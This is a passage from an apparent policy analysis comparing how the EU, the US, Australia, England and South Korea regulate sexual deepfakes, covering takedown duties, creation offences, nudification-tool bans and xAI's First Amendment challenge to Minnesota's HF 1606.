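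National authorities handle enforcement for most small apps, as Köver describes. One of them, Germany's Federal Network Agency, got more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. But the regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform. Grok belongs to both groups, since xAI built the model and it runs inside X. ChatGPT and Gemini would also go to the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects one of these companies can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

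The split matters because some countries aren't ready to enforce the ban. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times. Belgium's draft law was awaiting a vote in parliament with no date set. The ban still binds companies there, because a regulation needs no national law to take effect, but it may be some time before any authority can fine a small Belgian app.

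The AI Act largely stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems, a form of preemption, so a government that wanted to ban these tools had to seek an EU rule. The Act leaves criminal law to the member states. Counting the tool ban as 27 national adoptions would be especially misleading, since most member states could not easily have passed it alone.

### From the states to Congress

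In the United States, states legislated before Congress did. Nine states had a law on synthetic intimate imagery of adults by the end of 2023, and 32 had some law on sexual deepfakes by January 2025. Congress then passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, unanimously in the Senate and by 409 votes to 2 in the House, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

MultiState presented this as Congress following the states. The order of events fits, and Congress also wrote a sharing offence, the kind of law most states had chosen. But Senator Ted Cruz introduced the federal bill in June 2024 in response to the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had made and circulated fake nudes of her. Snapchat left the images up for months, until Cruz's office contacted the company. School cases like this had been driving state laws too, so Congress may have been responding to the same problem as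 the states rather than copying them.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, and this includes a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that:

- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting
- the image is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational

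The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult carries up to 18 months. Like the EU directive, the Act does not punish someone for creating an image and keeping it.

Congress went well beyond most states by imposing a takedown duty on platforms. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that hosts users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. States had little room to impose this duty themselves because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, blocks most state laws that would make platforms liable for what their users post. This probably helps explain why so few state laws target technology companies. As in the EU, the lower level of government mostly wrote rules for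 individuals, and many of the rules for companies had to come from the higher level.

### The FTC and the 48-hour duty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the takedown duty. It can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week the duty took effect.

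Since then, the FTC has mostly worked on informing the public. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaint website if a platform misses the deadline. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a local news item, reports the agency's reminder that the duty covers deepfakes and copies of an image. The agency also scheduled a December event for librarians, the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). It does not seem to have announced a penalty against any platform or published removal times, so after six months other governments still can't learn from the rule's results.

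### Free-speech objections

Most of the free-speech criticism concerns the takedown duty rather than the criminal offense. Digital rights groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected that the takedown section lacks the criminal section's exception for matters of public concern, so a platform could receive a valid-looking request to remove a newsworthy picture. The Act also has no specific penalty for false requests and, unlike American copyright law, no counter-notice procedure that lets the person who posted something contest its removal. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

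The critics' main concern is about incentives. Suppose a platform thinks there is a chance q that a request is valid. If it leaves up an image that it should have removed, it expects to lose F in penalties. If it removes a lawful post, it loses v, the small value of that post. Removal is then the cheaper choice whenever:

q > v / (v + F)

As an invented example, if a post is worth $1 to the platform (v), the penalty is $50,000 and the FTC pursues one case in a hundred, then the expected penalty (F) is $500, and the platform should remove anything with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being covered. The threshold stays low for almost any plausible numbers because a single post is worth very little to a platform. The Act reinforces this incentive by protecting platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith.

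Supporters of the Act reply that wrongly leaving an intimate image up does more damage than wrongly removing a lawful post. A platform can restore the post a week later, but it cannot undo a week in which a victim's colleagues and family saw the image. A request must also include a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, and it can only concern intimate images, which limits the political speech at risk. Their reply seems a good argument for a fast deadline, but it is a weaker one against adding a counter-notice, since platforms could remove an image first and hear the objection afterwards.

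No court appears to have ruled on the takedown duty. In the best-known free-speech case so far, xAI has sued to block a state law, Minnesota's ban on nudification technology (Masnick, 2026).

### No preemption, and a stalled second bill

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause that overrides state laws on synthetic imagery. A state can keep a tougher law, pass a new one, or prosecute conduct that federal prosecutors could also charge. The Act therefore puts no legal pressure on states to pass such laws or to stop passing them.

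There is little sign that the federal Act discouraged states from legislating by making their own laws seem unnecessary. Of the five states without any law on sexual deepfakes in July 2025, three passed one within the next year, after the federal Act. This is weak evidence because so few states were left, but it is consistent with legislators wanting local prosecutors to be able to bring cases under state law.

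Congress has been slower to let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, while the Grok incident was still in the news, but the House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks members' positions. The bill would allow a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake to sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent. The person could also sue anyone who asked for and received the image, or who kept it in order to pass it on. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

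The bill would fill two gaps in the TAKE IT DOWN Act by covering the creation of fake images and by ruling out the defence that an image was labelled as fake. It would also set a national minimum, leaving in place any state law that protects victims at least as well.

Digital rights groups much prefer this bill to the takedown duty. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* praises its narrow wording and links to an endorsement by CDT. The groups probably prefer the bill because it targets the people who make and share the images, so platforms have no incentive to remove lawful posts.

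The delay is therefore hard to blame on free-speech objections. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders in the House held the bill back to deny a success to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic sponsor who may run for president. Raw Story is a partisan site repeating anonymous sources, so this is only a possible explanation. The pressure-valve effect may also explain the delay, since victims in many states can already sue under state law. In November Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). If the House doesn't hold one before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again, as they did after an earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but died in the House.

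### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

At the highest level, pressure could come from an international treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and Article 16 requires countries that join to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent.

But the article probably doesn't cover synthetic images. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of an adult that was "private at the time of the recording". Nobody recorded the naked body in a fabricated picture, so the definition leaves much the same gap as England's 2015 offence did. The convention also lets countries require an intent to cause harm, a condition that several governments have removed from their own laws. Countries can go further than the convention requires.

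No government appears to have passed a law on synthetic imagery because of the convention. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and it opened for signature only in October 2025. By that month, 44 American states had laws covering images of adults, and South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom had also acted. The convention may have more influence later, in countries that have no law on intimate images. If they copy its definition word for word, their laws will cover leaked photographs but not fabricated ones.

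## How the rules changed as they spread: Australia and a five-way comparison

A legislature that borrows a law rarely copies all of it. Political scientists call it reinvention when a policy's content changes as it passes from earlier to later adopters. Convergence means that policies grow more alike, for whatever reason. Suppose Scotland copied England's creation offence but added a ban on possessing the images. That would be reinvention, and it would leave the two laws less alike than an exact copy would. If England later added the same ban for its own reasons, the laws would converge. Laws can also converge when neither country has borrowed from the other, but this would not involve reinvention.

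Counting how many jurisdictions have adopted a law doesn't show these differences. South Korea and the United States both have a national law against synthetic intimate imagery, but someone who makes such an image and keeps it private faces up to seven years in prison under the Korean law and commits no crime under the American federal one. Australia is a good example of how these differences arise, because its states and its federal Parliament have different legal powers over the same conduct.

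### State laws and Noelle Martin's campaign

Australia had laws on fabricated images before most people had heard of deepfakes. Noelle Martin was 18 when she found that someone had pasted her face onto pornographic pictures, years before software could do it automatically. She became a leading campaigner for new laws, and in 2017 New South Wales passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent that covered altered images as well as real ones. Virginia, the first American state to pass such a law, did so in 2019.

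By 2024 every Australian state and territory had made it an offence to share intimate images without consent. Many of these offences were broad enough to cover synthetic images, although the courts had hardly tested this, according to Codea's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*.

Victoria was the first state to go further, making it a crime in 2022 to produce an intimate image of someone without consent. Its definition of producing includes generating an image digitally. The change was part of a wider bill on sexual offences, so a deepfake scandal probably didn't prompt it.

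### The eSafety Commissioner

Australia's first federal law made for this problem was civil rather than criminal. The *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018* let the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, send a removal notice to the person who posted an intimate image, the service where it appeared or the company that hosted it. Victims complain to the Commissioner, whose staff then deal with the platform. The *Online Safety Act 2021* replaced this scheme and cut the deadline for obeying a notice from 48 hours to 24.

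The Commissioner rarely needs a formal notice. Julie Inman Grant, then Commissioner, told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that informal requests had worked in more than 80 percent of cases, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*. In the following financial year, her office got more than 85 percent of image-based abuse material removed, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. Other governments could learn more from these figures than from a first conviction, because the scheme exists to get images removed. But the figures don't show how quickly the images came down or how many victims never complained.

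The Commissioner can also ask a court to fine the person responsible. The first such case over deepfakes concerned Anthony Rotondo, who posted 12 fabricated images of six Australian women on MrDeepFakes. In October 2023 the Federal Court ordered him to take all reasonable steps to get images of the women removed, and it later issued a warrant charging him with contempt. In September 2025 the court fined him A$343,500 plus costs. Justice Erin Longbottom called his breaches "serious, deliberate and sustained", according to Women's Agenda's *Anthony Rotondo fined $343,500 for deepfakes of six prominent Australian women*.

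The case took almost two years, and a large fine means little to someone with no money. The Australian Human Rights Commission and the federal police union both raised this problem at the Senate inquiry into a proposed criminal law.

### A federal crime of sending, not making

Australian federal criminal law had a gap much like the one in England's 2015 offence. It punished people who sent "private sexual material" to menace, harass or offend, but only if the person shown could reasonably expect privacy, as Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* explains. Federal prosecutors told the inquiry that the offence would generally not cover pasting a victim's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, because people don't expect privacy for an ordinary picture of their face. The old offence probably applied if the underlying video was a secret recording of the victim.

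Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced this offence on 3 September 2024. A person now commits a crime by using a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material depicting another adult while knowing that the adult does not consent, or being reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes not giving consent any thought. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, and the offence covers both real and fake images. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the image.

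The Act exempts material that a reasonable person would consider acceptable to send, and uses such as police work and medicine. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, still thought the offence too broad and the penalties potentially disproportionate, since comparable state offences carried about three years. The AIIA, a technology industry group, supported the bill as "harms-specific and technology-neutral" in its *Submission to Inquiry into the Criminal Code Amendment Deepfake Sexual Material Bill* (2024) and argued that Australia could regulate AI faster by filling gaps in existing law.

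The Act also applies the seven-year maximum to a sender who has already received at least three civil penalty orders for online abuse, a provision the government kept because it was in the previous offence. Inman Grant said that, as far as she knew, her office had never dealt with anyone who offended more than three times. Queensland police added that such orders don't appear on a criminal record check, so officers might not know about them. The provision shows that the drafters worked from an Australian text. It is odd enough that finding it in another country's law would be good evidence of borrowing.

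Children can also commit the offence, because federal criminal responsibility starts at age ten. The image must show an adult, so police could charge a pupil who shared a fake nude of a teacher. The Law Council wanted prosecutors to approve any case against a child under 16, as Victoria and New South Wales require, but Parliament did not add this requirement to the Act.

Many witnesses asked why the bill did not punish people who make an image and keep it. The Attorney-General's Department answered that the federal Parliament has limited power to create crimes. The Constitution gives Parliament power over postal, telephone and similar services, so it can punish someone for sending an image over the internet. States have general power over crime and usually deal with the creation of images.

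Some lawyers thought the department was too cautious. Michael Bradley, a solicitor, argued that making AI content would require an internet connection, which would bring it within federal power. This is true of nudification websites, but people can also download an image model and run it offline. An offence that depended on using the internet might not cover offline use. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, suggested banning people from accessing such images online, or relying on Parliament's power to carry out international obligations.

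The lack of a federal creation offence is therefore weak evidence that Australian legislators opposed one. Two more states have since passed creation offences. New South Wales now punishes altering or generating intimate images or audio of a real person without consent by up to three years in prison, according to Bailie. South Australia's offence covers AI-generated depictions and carries up to two years.

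Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW* describes New South Wales as following the federal government's lead. That may explain why the state's legislators took up the subject in 2025, but the federal Act had no separate creation offence for them to copy. Victoria had passed one three years earlier, so its law is a likelier model. If New South Wales worked from Victoria's law, adding audio was a reinvention, since Victoria's offence covers only still and moving images.

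### Restricting nudification tools

In September 2025 it was still legal in Australia to develop, host or promote a nudification tool (Women's Agenda, *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?*). The eSafety Commissioner acted against some of these services anyway, using rules meant to protect children. One set of standards requires high-risk AI tools to have safeguards against generating sexual material of children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach (Medianet, 2025).

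That month the Commissioner formally warned a British company under these standards. Its two nudification sites, among the most visited in the world, had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and people had used them to make images of pupils at Australian schools. In 2026 eSafety took action against another service, with nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, under codes that limit children's access to adult material. These rules protect adults only as a side effect, because a company could comply by reliably rejecting photographs of children and keeping children off its site, while still making fake nude images of women.

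By then, the government had announced a wider plan, which followed a recommendation from a review of the Online Safety Act. The plan would put the onus on technology companies, according to the Minister for Communications' *Taking stand against abusive technology*. The government did not take up a bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, that would have made it a crime to download or supply tools designed mainly to create child sexual abuse material.

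Parliament passed the plan on 25 November 2026 as part of a broad online safety law, after a deal between the government and the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The new powers over nudification tools took effect almost immediately. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can order companies to remove or block any app or website "predominantly designed or used" for making fake nudes.

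This measure, often called a ban, restricts access to the tools but does not seem to make building one a crime. The draft in the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would give app stores and search engines that receive a notice 24 hours to remove an app, links to it or advertising for it. This approach makes sense given Inman Grant's 2024 statement to senators that app stores did not consistently enforce their own policies.

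The word "predominantly" leaves out general-purpose tools. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 images a nudification app makes each day are fake nudes, compared with 100,000 of the 10 million a chatbot makes. The Commissioner could act against the app but not the chatbot, even though the chatbot makes over 100 times as many fake nudes. Grok would probably not be subject to these notices for this reason, although the same law also places a general duty of care on online services. The test does cover an app advertised for trying on swimwear if most people use it to make fake nudes of others. Tennessee's rule, which depends on what a tool was designed to do, might not cover that app.

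### Did other governments copy the regulator?

There is little evidence that other countries have copied Australia's specialist regulator. The best candidate is Ireland, whose Law Reform Commission recommended a digital safety commissioner in 2016 and pointed to Australia and New Zealand as models. Ireland has had an Online Safety Commissioner since 2023. But in 2016 the Australian office dealt mainly with the bullying of children and had no removal scheme for intimate images of adults, so the 2016 recommendation could not have been based on that scheme.

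The signs are weaker elsewhere. A committee of British MPs asked for a body like the eSafety Commissioner, but Britain relies on Ofcom. Fiji's Law Reform Commission keeps a copy of the Online Safety Act on its website, which suggests interest but does not prove that Fiji borrowed from the Act.

The American and British takedown duties also differ from Australia's in what starts the deadline. In the United States and Britain, the 48 hours run from the victim's report to the platform, while in Australia the 24 hours run from the regulator's notice. If Congress or the British government borrowed from Australia, they took a time limit that Australia had already shortened and left out the regulator who acts for the victim.

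Cost may be part of the explanation. Adding a few words to a criminal offence costs little, while a regulator needs staff to investigate complaints and negotiate with platforms every day.

Other governments pay attention to Australian internet policy. At least 20 countries are trying to emulate its ban on social media for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, according to The Nightly's *Australia accuses big tech firms of ‘dirty tricks’*. They had little time to learn whether the ban worked, so this may also be emulation in the technical sense of copying a policy without evidence that it works. Nothing similar seems to have happened with Australia's image scheme, even though it is much older and has published results.

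Individual experts have more visibly carried ideas between countries. McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak's submission to the Senate inquiry supported a creation offence, and a few months later McGlynn told British peers about Victoria's law. McGlynn then gave evidence in the Rotondo case. McGlynn writes in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* that Justice Longbottom relied on this evidence to find that civil penalties can deter others and that deepfakes do as much harm as authentic images.

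### The five jurisdictions compared

The table compares rules on images of adults. Each entry gives the year the rule was passed or took effect, the mental element or other main condition, and the maximum penalty, where these are clear. The table includes state and national laws where they fill a gap at the federal or EU level. "None listed" means Bailie records no such offence.

| Target | England and Wales | South Korea | Australia | United States | European Union |
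|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 2024; no reasonable belief in consent; 6 months, or 2 years with a sexual motive or intent to distress | 2020; against the person's will; now 7 years | 2024; knows of or is reckless about lack of consent; 6 years, or 7 for the maker | 2025; knowing, with intended or actual harm; 2 years | Due June 2027; intentional, serious harm likely; national maximum of at least 1 year |
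| Threatening to share | 2024; intends to cause fear or is reckless about it; 2 years | 2024; intentional threat; minimum of 1 year | No specific federal offence; Victoria: 3 years | 2025; to coerce, intimidate, extort or distress; 18 months | Due June 2027; to coerce; national maximum of at least 1 year |
| Creating | 2026; intentional, no reasonable belief in consent; 6 months | 2024; no intent to share needed; 7 years | No federal offence; Victoria and New South Wales: 3 years; South Australia: 2 years | No federal offence; Texas: 1 year; Florida: wilful, 5 years | No EU duty; Netherlands: intentional, 1 year |
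| Requesting | 2026; intentional, no reasonable belief in consent; 6 months | None listed, but buying is a crime | None listed | No federal offence; Florida: wilful, 5 years | No EU duty |
| Possessing | No general offence | 2024; no intent to share needed; 3 years | None listed | No federal offence; Florida: intent to promote maliciously, 5 years | No EU duty; Netherlands: 1 year |
| Failing to remove | 2026; 48 hours from a victim's report; Ofcom enforces | Regulator seeks removal or blocking | 2018; now 24 hours from the regulator's notice; civil penalty | 2026; 48 hours from a victim's request; over $50,000 per violation | General duty to act on reports, with no fixed deadline |
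| Supplying the tool | 2026; reasonable-person test; 3 years | None listed | 2026; removal and blocking notices | No federal rule; a few states have one | 2026; intended purpose, or foreseeable misuse without safeguards; €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |

The laws have converged most on sharing. Four of the five jurisdictions punish it, the EU requires its member states to do so by June 2027, and all five cover fabricated images. They differ on what state of mind and what harm the offence requires. Suppose a man posts a fake sex video of a colleague because he admires her. He commits a crime in England, South Korea and Australia, but American prosecutors would have to show that the post harmed her, and the EU directive applies only if serious harm was likely.

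A simple measure of convergence is the number of targets that two jurisdictions both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. England covers six of the seven targets. US federal law covers three of those six (sharing, threats and failure to remove) and nothing else, so the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5. At the start of 2025 the overlap was zero, because the United States had no federal law of this kind. The two countries have converged quickly, but federal law still leaves half of the targets England covers to the states.

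The five jurisdictions agree much less on creation, possession and tools. Only South Korea punishes possession everywhere in its territory, and only England and the EU put direct duties on the people who supply the tools.

These differences count as reinvention only if one law descended from another, and nobody has shown such descent for most pairs in the table. Scotland is a better-documented example, since its proposals copy the English offences for individuals but reinvent the supplier rule, which affects technology companies, in a narrower form.

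### An image that nobody else sees

The laws differ most clearly in how they treat someone who makes a realistic nude picture of a colleague, keeps it and shows it to no one.

In England and Wales, making a synthetic intimate image of someone without their consent has been a crime since February 2026, even if the image is never shared, and carries up to six months in prison. In South Korea, making one carries up to seven years, and keeping it is a separate offence. EU law does not require member states to punish someone who makes such an image but does not share it, but the Netherlands does, with a maximum sentence of one year.

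In Australia, whether creating a synthetic intimate image is a crime depends on the state. A man who makes one in Tweed Heads, New South Wales, could get three years in prison. Bailie names no creation offence in Queensland, so a man who does the same across the border on the Gold Coast has apparently committed no crime unless he shares the image.

American federal law doesn't cover him either. He could get five years in Florida, where it is a crime to wilfully generate such an image without consent. Texas is less clear, because its 2023 law required intent to deceive, which is hard to prove if he never shows anyone what he made. The Texas offence once covered only videos, but Bailie describes it as covering "deep fake media", which apparently includes still pictures.

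The main argument for punishing someone who makes a fake intimate image but doesn't share it is that making the image resembles voyeurism. Clare McGlynn points out that most jurisdictions punish someone who secretly films a person undressing, whether or not he shares the film. The comparison is imperfect because a fabricated image, unlike a voyeur's film, doesn't reveal anything real that the victim had kept private. McGlynn also argues that a digital file can leak through hacking or by accident, so making one puts the victim at risk even if the maker intends to keep it to himself. Opponents can reply that this risk justifies a duty to store the file securely or delete it as much as it justifies a prison sentence, although few victims would be satisfied with secure storage.

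Police will rarely learn about such a picture unless the maker tells someone, a hacker exposes it or somebody finds it on his computer. Even then, the English offence may be hard to prove. If the man says a friend made the picture unasked, prosecutors have to show that he created or requested it. They also have to show that he did so after the offence took effect in February 2026, since the law does not punish keeping an older image. Korean prosecutors can avoid both problems by charging him with possession.

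## Market pressure: rules on the companies that supply the tools

A law against making or sharing synthetic intimate images costs companies almost nothing, but a rule on suppliers makes them build filters, drop features or risk penalties. Companies can respond in ways that an individual offender can't, such as suing the government, blocking users where the rule applies or moving to another country. A government that expects these responses may write a weaker rule or none at all.

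### Regulatory competition and the Brussels effect

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set their rules to attract or keep businesses that could move. The usual fear is a "race to the bottom", in which each government offers looser rules than the last. A common example is American company law, since many large firms incorporate in Delaware for its law and courts.

Markets can also spread strict rules. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies follow an EU rule worldwide because that suits them better than running separate versions of a product. Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for this:

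- Market size: the regulated market is too valuable for companies to leave.
- Regulatory capacity: the government has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rule.
- Stringent standards: the rule is stricter than those of other markets, so a company that obeys it usually satisfies them too.
- Inelastic targets: companies can't escape the rule by moving. Consumer protection rules usually meet this condition because the consumers stay where they are.
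- Non-divisibility: for legal, technical or economic reasons, a company can't easily sell one version in the strict market and another elsewhere.

The Brussels effect first changes what companies do and may later change other governments' laws. A company that already obeys the strict rule everywhere has a reason to ask its own government to adopt it, so that its domestic rivals bear the same cost.

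For software, the last condition is often the hardest to meet. Whether a company splits its product depends on what the banned feature earns elsewhere and what a separate version costs. As an invented example, a feature earns $200,000 a year in each of the 50 American states, and a restricted version costs $300,000 a year to run. If k states ban the feature in the same words, one restricted version is enough for all of them. In millions of dollars, the company gains by keeping the feature in the other states as long as:

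0.2 × (50 − k) > 0.3

It drops the feature everywhere only when 49 states have banned it. But if every state words its ban differently and needs its own version, the condition becomes:

0.2 × (50 − k) > 0.3 × k

The company now drops the feature once 21 states have acted. Reinvention could therefore make a group of state laws more powerful, because complying separately with each state's different rules is expensive. Even without a law, a scandal can lead the company to drop the feature if lost users and advertisers start to cost it more than the feature earns.

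### Why the early laws avoided market pressure

Neither mechanism could have much effect while legislatures were passing sharing and creation offences. These laws imposed no costs on any industry, so no company had a reason to lobby against them or threaten to leave. An offender could move to a state with weaker laws, but hardly anyone would give up a job and a home to do so, and states would not compete to attract offenders. Companies also had no product to standardise across markets.

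The federal takedown duty imposed costs on platforms, but they could not avoid a national rule by moving to another state, and several large platforms endorsed the bill. The speed with which all these laws passed is therefore poor evidence of how legislatures behave when a rule would cost companies money and those companies could move elsewhere.

### Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas

Ding and colleagues found only five state laws that explicitly target technology actors. Two of them cover places where the images appear. California requires social media platforms to give users an accessible way to report the images, and New York lets victims seek a court order requiring a website to remove them. The other three, all from 2025, cover the software that makes the images.

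Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools "designed for the purpose of creating" the banned material. This wording fits specialised apps but probably not general-purpose chatbots, whose makers designed them for other things. Arkansas's rule could apply to a chatbot because it depends on how somebody used the tool and on the provider's safeguards.

Texas law mentions providers mainly to protect them. The law makes it an offence for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but exempts some providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software. The exemption partly solves a problem that Ding and colleagues found in several state laws, which ban creating such images but don't define who the creator is. When a user types a request and a company's server produces the picture, a prosecutor could argue that either the user or the company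 created it.

The two rules that are easiest on general-purpose AI come from states where Elon Musk's companies have invested heavily. xAI built its largest data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and X and SpaceX have their headquarters in Texas. Regulatory competition would produce this pattern. However, all three states legislated before the Grok incident, when specialised apps were the obvious target, and three states are too few to tell which explanation is right.

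### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota passed a much broader rule, known by its bill number, HF 1606. It applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They must not let a user nudify an image or video, or do it on a user's behalf. Under the law, an image is nudified if:

- someone has altered or generated it to show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and
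- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, according to MPR News (2026), and victims can sue for damages. The law exempts work that depends substantially on a human creator's technical or artistic skill, so an artist can still make such a picture by hand in Photoshop. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering apps and other interfaces but not the underlying AI models.

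The ban requires no proof that the company intended or knew about the misuse. It has no exception for consent and no defence for a company with good safeguards. By contrast, the UK's tool offence has a defence of reasonable steps, and the EU's ban takes both consent and safeguards into account.

The bill had local origins. In February 2026 three women told a House committee that a man they had known and trusted had made sexual images of them, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of them, Jessica Guistolise, had learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. She said he had made images of more than 80 other women. The Grok incident gave legislators another reason to act. In March the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN sent them an estimate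 that a new image tool on a prominent social media site had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The Minnesota House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). So a rule with large penalties for AI companies was about as popular with legislators as the laws against individual offenders. But Minnesota had little investment from xAI to lose, so the vote is a weak test of whether competition for investment discourages such rules.

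### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, five days before the law took effect.

| 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The governor signs HF 1606 |
| 27 July | xAI sues in federal court |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary restraining order |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| 4 September | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |
| By 9 September | Frank refuses to suspend the law during the appeal |
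| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit appeals court suspends enforcement |

Frank ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited too long. He reasoned that a company expecting serious harm would not have let nearly three months pass after the governor signed the bill, and wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). His rulings did not settle whether the law is constitutional. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in the end, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In August the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

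The Eighth Circuit's order put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so this one may be a good sign for xAI. But it was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Minnesota may still be able to enforce the law against other companies, because xAI's original motion asked the court to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

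### The free-speech arguments

xAI's legal claims rest on the First Amendment. American courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which means that the law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that restricts speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny. It needs an important aim and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

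Both sides agree that the state has a strong interest in preventing these images. They disagree about nearly everything else:

| Issue | xAI's argument | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The law restricts images because of what they show | The law restricts a feature of a tool, and users make the images |
| Nudity | "Intimate part" includes body parts that people routinely show in public | The harm lies in exposing what a person chose to cover in that picture |
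| Consent | The law bans images that the person shown agreed to | A consenting adult can take a real nude photograph |
| Satire and art | The law has no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work | People can make such work with their own skill, and the law covers only believable images |
| Fault | A company is liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to stop it | xAI knows how much abuse its tool produces and has not stopped it |
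| Alternatives | Existing laws on sharing are less restrictive | Those laws apply only after someone has made and shared the image |

The state's first answer looks vulnerable because the law's definition depends on what a picture shows. A company can offer a tool that adds hats to pictures of people but not one that makes them appear bare-chested. The state replies that the law targets the harm of unwanted exposure, not any idea a picture expresses.

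The state's answer on consent is also weak. A woman who wants an AI-edited nude of herself harms nobody, and her being able to take a photograph instead doesn't explain why the state should ban the edit. xAI's example of satire is an image of a male politician edited to look like a shirtless strongman. The state accepts that a user couldn't make a believable version with an automatic tool, but says the user could make it in Photoshop.

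Minnesota's position is stronger on the scale of the abuse. xAI is asking the court to strike down the whole law, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI says it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The state objects in its brief that xAI gave no comparable figures for lawful images.

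The law also has critics with no sympathy for xAI. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, writes that people should shun nudification apps and those who use them, but calls the statute badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. He bases this mainly on a comparison with Minnesota's revenge-porn law, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020. That law survived largely because it covers only private images that someone intentionally shares without consent, and it has seven exemptions for uses such as journalism, medicine and research. HF 1606 lacks most of these limits.

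Some of the women whose case led to the law reject xAI's suggestion that Minnesota should rely on narrower laws. Molly Kelley, one of the three who testified, told FOX 9 in *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that creating the image causes the harm, but existing laws cover only sharing. Her point supports some rule on creation, but it doesn't justify banning images made with consent. A narrower supplier rule, with exceptions for consensual images and for companies with reasonable safeguards, would address several of xAI's objections and still cover what happened to her.

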